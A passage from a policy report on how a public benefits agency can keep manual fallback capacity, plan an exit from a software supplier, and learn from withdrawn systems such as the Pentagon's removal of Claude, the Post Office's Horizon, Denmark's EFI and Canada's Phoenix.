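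That is a large relative gain from a very low base. The result is still well below 0.5, Park and colleagues' threshold for resilience, which the simulation reached only when people did 40% of tasks unaided.

The right percentage also depends on quantities that an agency would have to measure for itself. Suppose a rule fixes the share of unaided work at *s*, so that *D* = 1 − *s*. Leaving out the tiny *ε*, capability in the equation above settles at

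*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

or close to zero if this is negative. With 20% unaided work, (1 − *s*)/*s* is 4. If people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn, capability settles at 0.6. If they forget at a fifth of that rate, it settles at 0.2. The same rule could therefore sustain a reasonable level of skill in one office and very little in another.

The model has not been tested on the point that matters most. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each field from a single result, and a rate can always be chosen to fit one result, so the fit does not test the model. One of those results is the disputed fall in Poland, and another is the gap in the students' exam scores, which reflects missed learning rather than forgetting. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school test scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but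 they accept that this cannot establish a cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis. The model also implies that recovery from near-total dependence would be extremely slow, whereas the accountants were improving within about two years, though their firm could bring in knowledge from outside and a whole society could not.

An agency can use the model's general idea that regular unaided work preserves skill and that a little may not be enough. It should not treat 20% as a safe amount or 0.85 as a threshold to watch for.

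### What a manual fallback contains

A manual fallback needs a written procedure that a caseworker can follow from application to payment. It should set out who may start the fallback, where staff will work, how they calculate each kind of income and who authorises the money. The accountants' manuals were useful because the accountants had just worked through the cases themselves. A manual that the software's supplier wrote at launch may describe only which button to press. Even a good manual needs people who understand the rules, for the reason Bainbridge gave, and it needs revision whenever the legislation changes.

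Staff also need the records, because a caseworker handling a change in someone's circumstances must know what the agency pays that person now, on what evidence, and into which bank account. The agency could copy these details weekly in a format that ordinary office software can open, and keep the copy somewhere separate and secure. Staff could also use the archive of original applications that the agency needs for checking decisions, provided they can search it without the decision software.

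The people on the fallback list must be trained and current. A caseworker could count as current after deciding a set number of claims unaided in the past three months with an acceptable error rate, but not on the basis of a certificate from a course four years ago. The list should also have more than one person for every essential task, since the accounting firm lost most of its remaining knowledge when one employee resigned.

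A priority rule sets the order in which staff handle claims. The agency might put new applicants with no other income first, followed by people at risk of eviction and people whose payments are about to end. The agency should set the order in advance, because staff under pressure will otherwise tend to help whoever telephones most often. The rule must also work without the software. If only the software can identify applicants with no income, staff will have to open every envelope to find them.

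Once a year, the agency could run a drill in which the fallback team handles a week's worth of urgent claims from start to finish without the software. This would test whether caseworkers can reach the records and get a payment to the bank, whereas deciding 50 old claims in a meeting room would test only their knowledge of the rules. The agency would record how long each claim took and how many were wrong, and could run the same claims through the software afterwards for comparison. To protect claimants, the team could hand back any claim that was running late.

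Finally, a fallback needs a time limit, after which the agency must have something else in place. Staff tire and make more mistakes, the backlog grows, and claims that could wait in the first week become urgent by the eighth.

### What paper could carry in Ireland

A long outage in Ireland shows why records and time limits matter. On 14 May 2021, criminals launched a ransomware attack on the Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service, encrypting its files so that they could demand payment. The executive shut down its computer systems nationwide to contain the attack. Hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments but continued emergency care, using paper notes and passing on test results by hand or by telephone. The attackers released a decryption key within a week, but restoring the systems took about four months.

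When the computers are down, people can still record new information on paper, such as a patient's temperature or a benefits applicant's income. But a blank form doesn't contain last year's scan or last month's payment, and nobody can quickly search a room full of forms for every patient still waiting for a result. Paper also moves slowly between buildings, and somebody has to type in what staff wrote once the computers are back.

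The attack took away Irish hospitals' records and messages, but doctors and nurses kept their clinical skills because they had been treating patients all along. A benefits agency may lack this advantage. If software makes its decisions, the same attack would remove both the records and the system that decides.

The agency would face an easier problem if it suspended its software because of the student-loan error. Its email, archive and payment system would still work, and caseworkers would only have to make the decisions themselves. It should still rehearse at least once without any of these systems, because the attack on Ireland's health service came without warning.

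### How many people the agency needs

At 30 minutes a claim, 31 caseworkers working 1,600 hours a year could do all the agency's work by hand if they did nothing else. If each spends 100 of those hours on training and drills, the agency needs about 33.

Suppose the priority rule classes 15% of claims as urgent. That is 15,000 a year, or 1,250 a month, which five caseworkers can decide. The other 85,000 wait, so the backlog grows by about 7,100 a month. The table shows the results for larger teams.

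| Caseworkers | Decisions a month | Growth of the backlog each month | Backlog after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 7,083 | 21,250 |
| 12 | 3,000 | 5,333 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| 33 | 8,250 | 83 | 250 |

Even on favourable assumptions, the agency needs at least five caseworkers. If they are out of practice and need 45 minutes for each claim, five can decide only about 830 a month, and more than 400 urgent claims are left undecided. The agency would then need seven or eight caseworkers to keep up, so it should plan with the time per claim measured in its drills, not the figure from an old staffing study.

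Some waiting claims also become urgent, since an applicant with savings may have none left after two months. If 5% of the waiting claims become urgent each month, the team will have about 350 extra urgent claims in the second month, which would require between one and two more caseworkers, and 690 in the third, which would require nearly three more. A team of eight could therefore handle the urgent work for about three months, but only if it kept to 30 minutes a claim and nobody fell ill, so a team of ten would be more prudent.

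The next step after the three months depends on why the agency stopped the software. If the supplier has corrected the loan rule, the software can quickly clear the backlog of about 21,000 claims, although caseworkers should check a sample first. If the agency has decided never to use the software again, processing the backlog by hand will take more than 10,000 hours, or seven caseworkers for a year in addition to the 33 needed for new claims. Backlogs were also a problem for Denmark's debt-collection authority and Canada's Phoenix payroll system, both much larger operations.

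The agency cannot recruit and train more than 20 caseworkers in the last week of the third month. It should decide within the first few weeks whether it is likely to need them. It should also keep a list of former caseworkers in other posts who attend a yearly refresher and have agreed to return. They would be slower than the core team at first, but unlike outside recruits, they have decided claims by hand before.

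In ordinary times, the core team needs enough real work to stay in practice. The agency has to re-decide a sample of 149 claims every quarter anyway to check the software. Split among a team of eight, that is about 75 claims each per year, or one or two a week. This is probably too few to keep them fast, and a random sample will contain few of the hardest claims. The team could also take on appeals and borderline cases.

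A more ambitious agency could decide 20% of all claims by hand permanently. This would take 10,000 hours a year, or between six and seven full-time caseworkers, so the agency would have enough people in daily practice to cover urgent claims at the start of a stoppage. In Park and colleagues' simulation, everyone did a fifth of their own tasks unaided, whereas a small manual team would maintain its own skills while everyone else's might continue to fade. The agency could rotate its caseworkers through the team, say for one day in five, which would spread the practice across more people but give each of them less of it.

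## What does it take to change supplier?

A team of eight to ten caseworkers can keep the fictional agency's urgent claims moving for about three months. After that, the agency will need another system if it stopped its software because the supplier went bankrupt, doubled the price or refused to correct an error. A public body is locked in when changing supplier costs so much that it never uses its legal right to do so. Even a customer with a very large budget can be slow to leave. In February 2026 the US Defense Department gave itself six months to remove one company's AI model, but by its own account took more than seven. The British Post Office began trying to replace its branch accounting system in 2015, and its contract with the original supplier runs to March 2027.

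### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in often starts with data. The agency's supplier keeps each claim in a proprietary database format, and the standard export may include the current payment but not the evidence behind it, earlier payments or the reasons for changes. A new supplier could use that export to pay claimants next month, but not to work out what the agency owes someone whose income it recorded wrongly last year.

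The agency also adapts the software to its work. Over the years, staff create letter templates, codes for unusual cases and automated workflows. If the product uses a language model, they also write prompts, the instructions that the model receives with each file. They adjust each prompt until that model gives good results, so if they switch to another model, they have to retest every prompt and rewrite some.

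The current supplier already has security clearance to handle confidential records, while a rival has to wait for it. Changing software also means losing experienced caseworkers' knowledge of which answers need a second look. The supplier's engineers may be the only people who know why the software treats some older claims differently. Without them, the agency may struggle to specify what a replacement must do, just as the Finnish accounting firm could not list everything its old software did.

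A low starting price can hide what it will cost to leave a supplier. Anthropic offered Claude, its language model, to US federal agencies at $1 per agency for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, and OpenAI and Google made similar offers in 2025.

The cost of leaving also limits how hard the agency can bargain. Suppose a rival would do its work for *P* a year under a contract of *T* years, and moving would cost *S*. The agency saves money by moving only if its present supplier charges more than

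*P* + *S*/*T*

a year. If the rival's price is €800,000, the contract lasts five years and moving costs €1.5 million, the present supplier can charge up to €1.1 million before the agency would gain by leaving. If the agency prepares well enough to cut the cost of moving to €500,000, that ceiling falls to €900,000. The preparation could therefore save up to €200,000 a year even if the agency stays. The calculation leaves out the risk that the migration fails, which gives the supplier still more room.

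### Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In March 2026 it was still the only one with models on the classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude mainly sorted and summarised intelligence reports. Analysts often used it through Maven Smart System, a platform run by the contractor Palantir that organises intelligence and helps identify targets.

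In talks over military use, Anthropic insisted that the department should not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that these uses were contrary to American values. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that the law, not a private company, should determine how to defend the country.

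On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. In March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had reportedly never given to an American company before. Anthropic called this illegal retaliation and sued.

The deadline then moved twice. Six months from the announcement would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and another of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) adds that the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, more than a quarter of the way through the restarted 180 days. The department's chief information officer could exempt critical work, but only where "no viable alternative" existed.

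Removing Claude first required finding where it was used. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use by 1 August. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that an application relied on Claude. Breaking Defense notes that even producing an accurate inventory could be complicated.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was the easy part. Staff also had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and the replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that installing even Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. She also worried that automation bias might increase at first, because users had learned where Claude tended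 to go wrong but did not yet know the new model's weaknesses.

In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, staff and contractors described the practical difficulties. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because people had created many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some users were deliberately slow to comply because they still needed Claude or expected the dispute to end.

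On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, does not specify what the 90% measures, so it could refer to systems, users or tasks. If the department moved the simplest work first, the remaining 10% could have been the hardest. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any model might fall behind its rivals.

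He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week of the 29 September deadline, including in military operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries the BBC's report of 5 October, which also quotes an official saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

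Both accounts rely on what people, several of them anonymous, told reporters, and neither includes an inventory that outsiders could check. Each account would be partly right if Palantir had moved most of Maven's functions off Claude and left it available for a few, which is possible. Progress was uneven elsewhere too. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported in June that the National Security Agency, part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version.

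Michael's later answer was narrower than the official's statement in October. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer did not rule out other uses, such as office work.

The courts have not settled whether Anthropic must stay out. The department had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of a constrained model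 shutting down during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the ruling, partly because the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse.

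A reversal could force the department to undo some of the work. Military Times reports that officials and contractors asked early on whether they should remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. An agency in a dispute with its supplier would face the same question. If its workflows suited only the new product, switching back would be as expensive as leaving.

The government has since tried to avoid depending on one supplier again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to adopt models from several companies and gives them 120 days to adapt their procurement, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said this would "prevent single points of failure", as quoted in CNA's *US says it will speed development and use of AI*. Using several suppliers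 should help if one leaves or falls behind, though their models can make many of the same mistakes.

### A customer with unusual power

The department finished sooner than Saunders's estimate would suggest, but it had advantages that a benefits agency lacks. On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified network, so a successor was available at once. Trump had also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI* reports. The department could move the replacement to the front of its own approval queue. It also kept Maven, so Palantir had to replace only one component of the platform.

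Seven months is therefore a poor forecast for a weaker customer with equally deep connections to its supplier. It may be too pessimistic for a body whose connections are shallow. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December 2025. Within hours of Trump's order, a department official told staff that it would disable Claude and preserve their history. People who use a model as a separate chat assistant can lose it within days and still have their other software.

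Michael said that some Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, while a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. These are impressions, and a public body would need to compare the old and new systems on the same cases to know whether its service works as well after the change. The reports on the phase-out also don't give a total cost, which a smaller body would need to judge whether it could afford to do the same.

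The same dispute may also arise with a new supplier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement included principles against mass domestic surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. The Spokesman-Review reported at the time that it was unclear how these differed from what Anthropic had wanted.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The Post Office has had far longer to change supplier. Its branches began using Horizon, the system that records their transactions and balances their accounts, in 1999. Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL built it, and Fujitsu continued to run it. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster in charge. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could cause such shortfalls.

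The Post Office depended on Fujitsu even for evidence about its own branches. Fujitsu controlled the archive that held the detailed transaction records, and the contract limited how many extracts the Post Office could request each year without paying more. A body in that position finds it hard to question its supplier as well as to leave it.

The Post Office began trying to replace Horizon before the judgment. In 2015 it hired IBM to supply new branch software, then dropped the project the following year. It later tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, and wrote off about £31 million when it abandoned that plan. In 2021 it started building its own replacement, called New Branch IT. By 2024 the estimated cost had risen from about £180 million to £1.1 billion, and expected completion had slipped from 2025 to 2030. The Post Office also gave up on this system. In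 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth up to about £490 million, under which a new supplier would take over Horizon and the Post Office would gradually replace it with existing commercial software.

Post Office branches cannot trade without an accounting system, so each time a project to replace Horizon failed, the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract, recently at about £40 million a year. The extension agreed in 2025 runs to March 2027, more than seven years after the High Court's judgment. Poor project management caused some of the delay, but lock-in meant the Post Office had to keep paying for Horizon after each failure.

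Horizon was harder to replace than Claude because it was the main record of what happened in more than 11,000 branches, and two decades of products and exceptions had been built into it. The 2025 plan is closer to the Pentagon's approach than earlier plans were, because it separates changing the operator from changing the software. If a new operator can run Horizon, the Post Office can replace it in stages without needing Fujitsu to stay until the last stage.

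### Preparing to leave

An exit plan is a written and tested plan for leaving a supplier, with dates, data transfers and a successor. The fictional agency should draft the plan before signing the first contract, while several suppliers are still competing and have a reason to accept its terms.

The plan has to allow enough time. Suppose the agency would need six months to choose a successor, five to configure and certify the new software, and three to run both systems side by side. If the supplier can end the contract on six months' notice, the agency could be without software for eight of those 14 months, and its caseworkers can manage without it for only three. The contract should therefore oblige the supplier to continue at the existing price for at least eight months after the notice expires. This clause would help little if the supplier went bankrupt, so some buyers also have a third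 party hold a copy of the source code, though they then need engineers who can run it.

Open formats have public documentation and can be read by any supplier's software, which reduces the work of moving data. The contract should list every field in the export, including old payments, the reasons for changes and the links to claimants' documents. The agency can test an export by giving a few files to a caseworker who has no access to the software. If she can work out what each person should have received over the past year, another supplier probably can too.

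The agency also needs the right to keep and reuse the rule tables, letter templates, workflows and prompts that configure the system. It should record the purpose of each prompt, with example files and their correct results, because the prompt's wording may not suit another model. With 500 such examples, it could test a candidate supplier's software in a few days. It could use the same examples to check every new release from its present supplier. Caseworkers and lawyers must confirm the results, since copying them from the old software would carry the student-loan error into the new software.

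Knowledge transfer works best while the agency and supplier are on good terms. The supplier's engineers could explain each major change to two of the agency's own staff, who would keep a list of known faults and workarounds. The contract can also set a daily rate for the supplier's help during an exit. The agency has to arrange that help in advance because it cannot threaten a reluctant supplier with presidential powers.

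The agency could also keep a second supplier in live use. If it sends a random tenth of its claims to that supplier's system, the system decides about 190 claims a week, using current rules and a working connection to the payment system. The agency learns what the second system costs and where it fails, but it pays two sets of fixed charges and has to change both systems whenever the law changes. It must also check that claimants in the same position receive the same payment from both. Handling a tenth of the claims does not prove that the second supplier can handle all of them, so the contract should include a test at full volume.

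For a benefit as small as the agency's, rehearsing a migration once a year may be cheaper. Staff would copy a set of files to another supplier's test system, recalculate the payments and compare them with the originals, while the live service continued. If they check 299 of the copied files at random and find none damaged, they can be 95% confident that the transfer damaged fewer than 1% of that set. Tests with real files need the same protection for claimants' data as the live service.

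The rehearsal also shows how much manual work to expect. Suppose the agency has 60,000 current claimants, 3% of the copied files fail to load, and each failure takes 20 minutes to repair. A full migration would then need 1,800 repairs, or 600 hours of work, which the agency can budget for. After the real move, the agency should check more decisions than usual for the first few months, because caseworkers will still be looking for the old product's mistakes rather than the new one's.

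### Rules on leaving a supplier

Rules on procurement and outsourcing require parts of this preparation. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should provide for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear licensing and pricing. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025. It does not cover national security systems, so it did not govern Claude's use on classified networks. It focuses on what agencies should negotiate, and an agency could comply without ever rehearsing an exit.

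Financial regulators go further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a provider without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, prepare to move its data to another provider or back in-house, and test its exit plans sufficiently. Its contracts must also include a transition period during which the old provider continues the service. A long enough transition period would close the gap in the fictional agency's timetable.

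The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, distinguishes two kinds of exit in *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021). In a planned exit, a bank leaves for commercial or strategic reasons and can expect some cooperation from the supplier. A "stressed exit" follows a serious disruption, such as the supplier's insolvency. The regulator expects banks to plan for both when an outsourced service is material, and to test the plans as far as possible. The distinction would help a benefits agency, since many exit plans assume that the supplier will cooperate. To plan for a stressed exit, the agency would have to assume that the supplier's staff and servers were unavailable from the first day, and rely on its own caseworkers and copies of the data.

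Neither of these financial rules applies to a benefits agency. A public body in the EU can, however, use the Data Act's rules on switching cloud and other data-processing services, which have applied since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice of a switch and must normally complete its part within another 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

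The agency in the example needs 14 months, so a provider that met the usual timetable would finish its part long before a successor was ready. The agency would have to start preparing well before it gave notice, or use its right to extend the timetable. Some of the Data Act's duties, including the ban on switching charges, also do not apply where a provider has built most of a service's main features for one customer. Benefits software is often built this way, so its buyer would have to negotiate those protections in the contract.

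## What happens when a public body withdraws a system?

A public body may have to stop a system before a new supplier is ready, or may decide that software should not do the work at all. England replaced its computed exam grades within four days in 2020. Denmark suspended its automated debt collection in 2015 and was still clearing up the records in 2026. This difference depended more on what each body had left after stopping its system than on the software.

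### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab, a research group, produced the broadest collection of cases. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. They found 61 systems, more than half of them in North America, and studied 12 in detail.

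Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and in many of those places the police may never have used it. So only about half the sample involves a public body giving up a system it was using.

Redden and colleagues also counted the factors behind each decision.

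| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

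The counts add up to 147, or more than two factors for each system. The most common factor is an agency's doubts about effectiveness, but the table doesn't show whether officials raised those doubts themselves or did so after a newspaper had. Outsiders clearly mattered once a system was running. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 cases involved critical media coverage. The 19 cases of "legal action" include nine in which city councils passed bans. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded when the study appeared.

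Some agencies struggled to withdraw systems even after they knew the systems were failing. In Indiana, an automated welfare system wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits. The contract still bound the state, which had a long legal dispute in court with the supplier. For two years, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud despite known problems. In 2017, the state legislature required staff to make those assessments manually.

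The sample cannot show how often public bodies withdraw systems, because few governments publish a list of the systems they use. It probably contains too many public controversies and too few systems that agencies quietly retired. It also has no comparison group of faulty systems that stayed in use, so it cannot show that protest or press coverage makes withdrawal more likely. The counts don't cover what agencies do after deciding to cancel a system, which matters a great deal to claimants.

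### Grades that teachers had already given

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had schools submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and rank the pupils who shared a grade. Its statistical model then estimated how many of each grade a school should receive, largely from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned those grades in rank order. The model relied on teachers' grades in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, but those grades had no influence on the results in larger classes.

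Pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, and pupils protested in the streets. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the results came out. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual announced that pupils could have the teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

England did not have to reassess any pupils because the exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June. Schools had submitted these grades as part of the process that fed the model. They provided a complete set of alternative decisions, made by people who knew the pupils, in a database that staff could use over a weekend.

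The replacement grades came quickly but were more generous than exam grades had been. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. Universities that had already filled their courses had to honour more offers. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, and some applicants had to wait a year. Ofqual brought grades back to roughly their earlier level only in 2023. A public body can withdraw a system quickly and still leave others to deal with much of the disruption.

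England also had to produce the grades only once that summer. A benefits agency that fell back on decisions already on file would still need a way to decide the claims that arrived the following week.

### Denmark's debt-collection system

SKAT, the Danish tax authority, collected overdue debts for the whole public sector, including unpaid taxes, fines and child support. It expected a new system, EFI, to automate much of this work, and it cut collection staff before the system had been shown to work. *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014), a report by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, describes the launch.

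In August 2013 SKAT stopped all debt collection while it moved 19.1 million claims against 600,000 debtors into EFI. It had listed errors to correct before the move but did not correct them all. Some claims, for example, had the wrong date for when the state's right to collect would expire. The move added more errors, such as duplicate claims. SKAT then launched EFI in stages, without planning how many people it would need to do the work of the missing functions by hand. By September 2014 it was using 80% of its collection division's resources to solve these problems, leaving 20% for collecting debts.

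A year later, in September 2015, a review of EFI by the government's legal adviser led SKAT to suspend all automatic collection. Less than a week afterwards, according to DKNYT, the press obtained a draft report by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture had found fundamental faults in EFI and its companion system, DMI, that could never be repaired, and advised SKAT to stop using both. The faults listed in one review of EFI, held by the Danish parliament (Folketinget), include deductions from people who no longer owed anything.

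Denmark had nothing comparable to the teachers' grades, because its fallback needed the same records as the software. The tax ministry's report, *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (Skatteministeriet, 2015), sorted 20.5 million claims by whether the state could still lawfully collect them. The ministry could not tell for 7.5 million of them, which had a face value of DKK 34.3 billion. It estimated that such a claim had an 81% chance of being valid, but a probability does not entitle the state to take money from a particular person's wages.

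Caseworkers had to review the claims by hand. In 2019 they reviewed about 400,000 and cleared some 325,000 for collection, according to *Oprydning* (2019), a notice from Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that had taken over the work. At that pace 7.5 million claims would take almost 19 years. A minister later told the Folketing that the recovery had proved more complex than expected, because large parts of the debt records contained data errors unrelated to expiry dates.

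More than five years after Accenture's advice, Denmark still relied on the old software, DMI. According to a funding document from the Folketinget's 2020–21 session, staff were collecting debts through both DMI, by then called the "temporary" system, and its replacement. The document puts the cost of developing the replacement at about DKK 1.3 billion.

Public arrears were DKK 71.9 billion in June 2015. By June 2026 they had reached 164 billion, according to B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026). The 2026 total includes debts owed by companies, people abroad and people who have died. The two figures may not cover exactly the same claims, and the earlier one is in 2015 prices. Interest also explains part of the rise. Jyllands-Posten's *Borgere over 50 år står for halvdelen af gælden til det offentlige* (2026) gives the usual rate as 6% a year. At 6% simple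 interest, 71.9 billion would grow to about 119 billion in 11 years with no payments and no new debts.

The amount of debt with faulty records is a better measure of the repair. It fell from DKK 53.6 billion at the end of 2021 to DKK 19.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Transportnyhederne's *Skatte- og vækstministeren vil afskrive 6,3 millioner mindre gældsposter* (2026). Staff had dealt with the largest claims first. In June 2026 the tax minister announced that the agency would write off up to 6.3 million of the remaining 8.7 million faulty items. Those 6.3 million items are worth about DKK 775 million, an average of DKK 123 each, which is less than the cost of having a caseworker check one.

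Taxpayers and the public bodies that were owed money bore much of the cost, but debtors suffered too. The minister acknowledged that some people had been unable to pay their debts for more than ten years. According to an Ombudsman's opinion published on Retsinformation, the state's legal database, the agency would accept payment of these debts only in special cases, such as when someone needed to prove they were free of debt. New claims can have the same problem. Rigsrevisionen noted that in 2024 the ministry sent DKK 5.8 billion of new company debt for collection although the ministry doubted that collecting it was lawful.

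### Phoenix, which Canada could not switch off

Canada's federal government removed its fallback before it switched on its new payroll system, Phoenix. In 2009 it decided to replace its ageing payroll software and move the pay work of 46 departments to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, expecting to save about C$70 million a year. The departments eliminated 1,200 pay adviser posts, and the centre started with about 460 advisers, many of them new to the job. Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016.

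Pay errors appeared at once. Some employees received too little or nothing, while others received too much and later had to repay it. In November 2017 Canada's Auditor General reported that more than 150,000 employees had pay requests waiting for attention. A second audit, in 2018, called the project an "incomprehensible failure". To stay within budget and on schedule, the executives in charge had removed or postponed important functions. They had also cancelled a pilot with one department that would have tested whether Phoenix was ready, and they had no adequate plan in case it wasn't.

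The Canadian government could not simply stop using its Phoenix pay system, because about 290,000 people needed their pay every two weeks. The old software was no longer in service, and the advisers who had understood each department's pay rules had retired or moved on. So the government kept Phoenix running and rebuilt the manual work around it, hiring hundreds of advisers and opening temporary pay offices. The cost has since reached several billion dollars, many times the original budget of C$310 million. This includes damages to employees, some of whom had missed mortgage payments.

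In 2025 the Canadian government chose Dayforce, a commercial payroll product, to replace Phoenix. It intends to move departments in stages and test the new system before each move, so in 2026 Phoenix still pays federal employees, ten years after its launch. Running two systems costs more in the short run, but this time the old one will still be available if the new one fails.

### Pausing one kind of decision in Australia

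Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefit who miss appointments or fail to look for work as agreed. The software suspends a payment automatically when someone misses a requirement. It also used to cancel the payment if the person did not get back in touch within about four weeks, and the person then had to apply again.

In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, so they had to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the software to allow for that. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the software had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without the consideration the law required. The employment department had known about the problem for months before it paused the cancellations. In 2025 it extended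 the pause to other kinds of penalty while it examined whether they were lawful, but automatic suspensions continued.

Stopping the automatic cancellations required no replacement staff. The hard part was noticing the fault and acting on it. When the software no longer cancels payments, people stay on benefit, and officials can take as long as they need to decide the rest. The government may pay some people who no longer meet the conditions, but that is usually easier to put right than leaving someone without rent money.

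An agency can use the same approach if it can separate one kind of decision from the others. If 2,000 of the fictional agency's yearly claims involve student loans, it could have caseworkers decide those and leave the rest to the software. That would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time post, whereas stopping the whole system would require 31 people to keep up with the work.

### Which differences mattered

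| | What prompted action | What could take over | Time taken | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Protests after results day | Teachers' grades already on file | Four days | Universities, and applicants who had to wait |
| Denmark's EFI | Legal review | Manual collection from unreliable records | Two years to suspend it, over ten to repair the records | Taxpayers, public creditors and debtors |
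| Canada's Phoenix | Pay errors from the first weeks | Very little, since the advisers and the old system had gone | Nine years to choose a successor | Federal employees and taxpayers |
| Australia's benefit cancellations | Discovery that the software no longer matched the law | Payments that continued by default | Over two years to pause them | People who wrongly lost benefits |

Whether a usable alternative existed plausibly explains much of why England moved quickly and Canada moved slowly. The effect of making no decision also matters. An Australian claimant keeps her benefit unless it is cancelled, whereas a Canadian employee gets nothing unless payroll is run. Danish debts fell between these cases, since nobody went hungry when collection stopped, but claims expired and interest accumulated.

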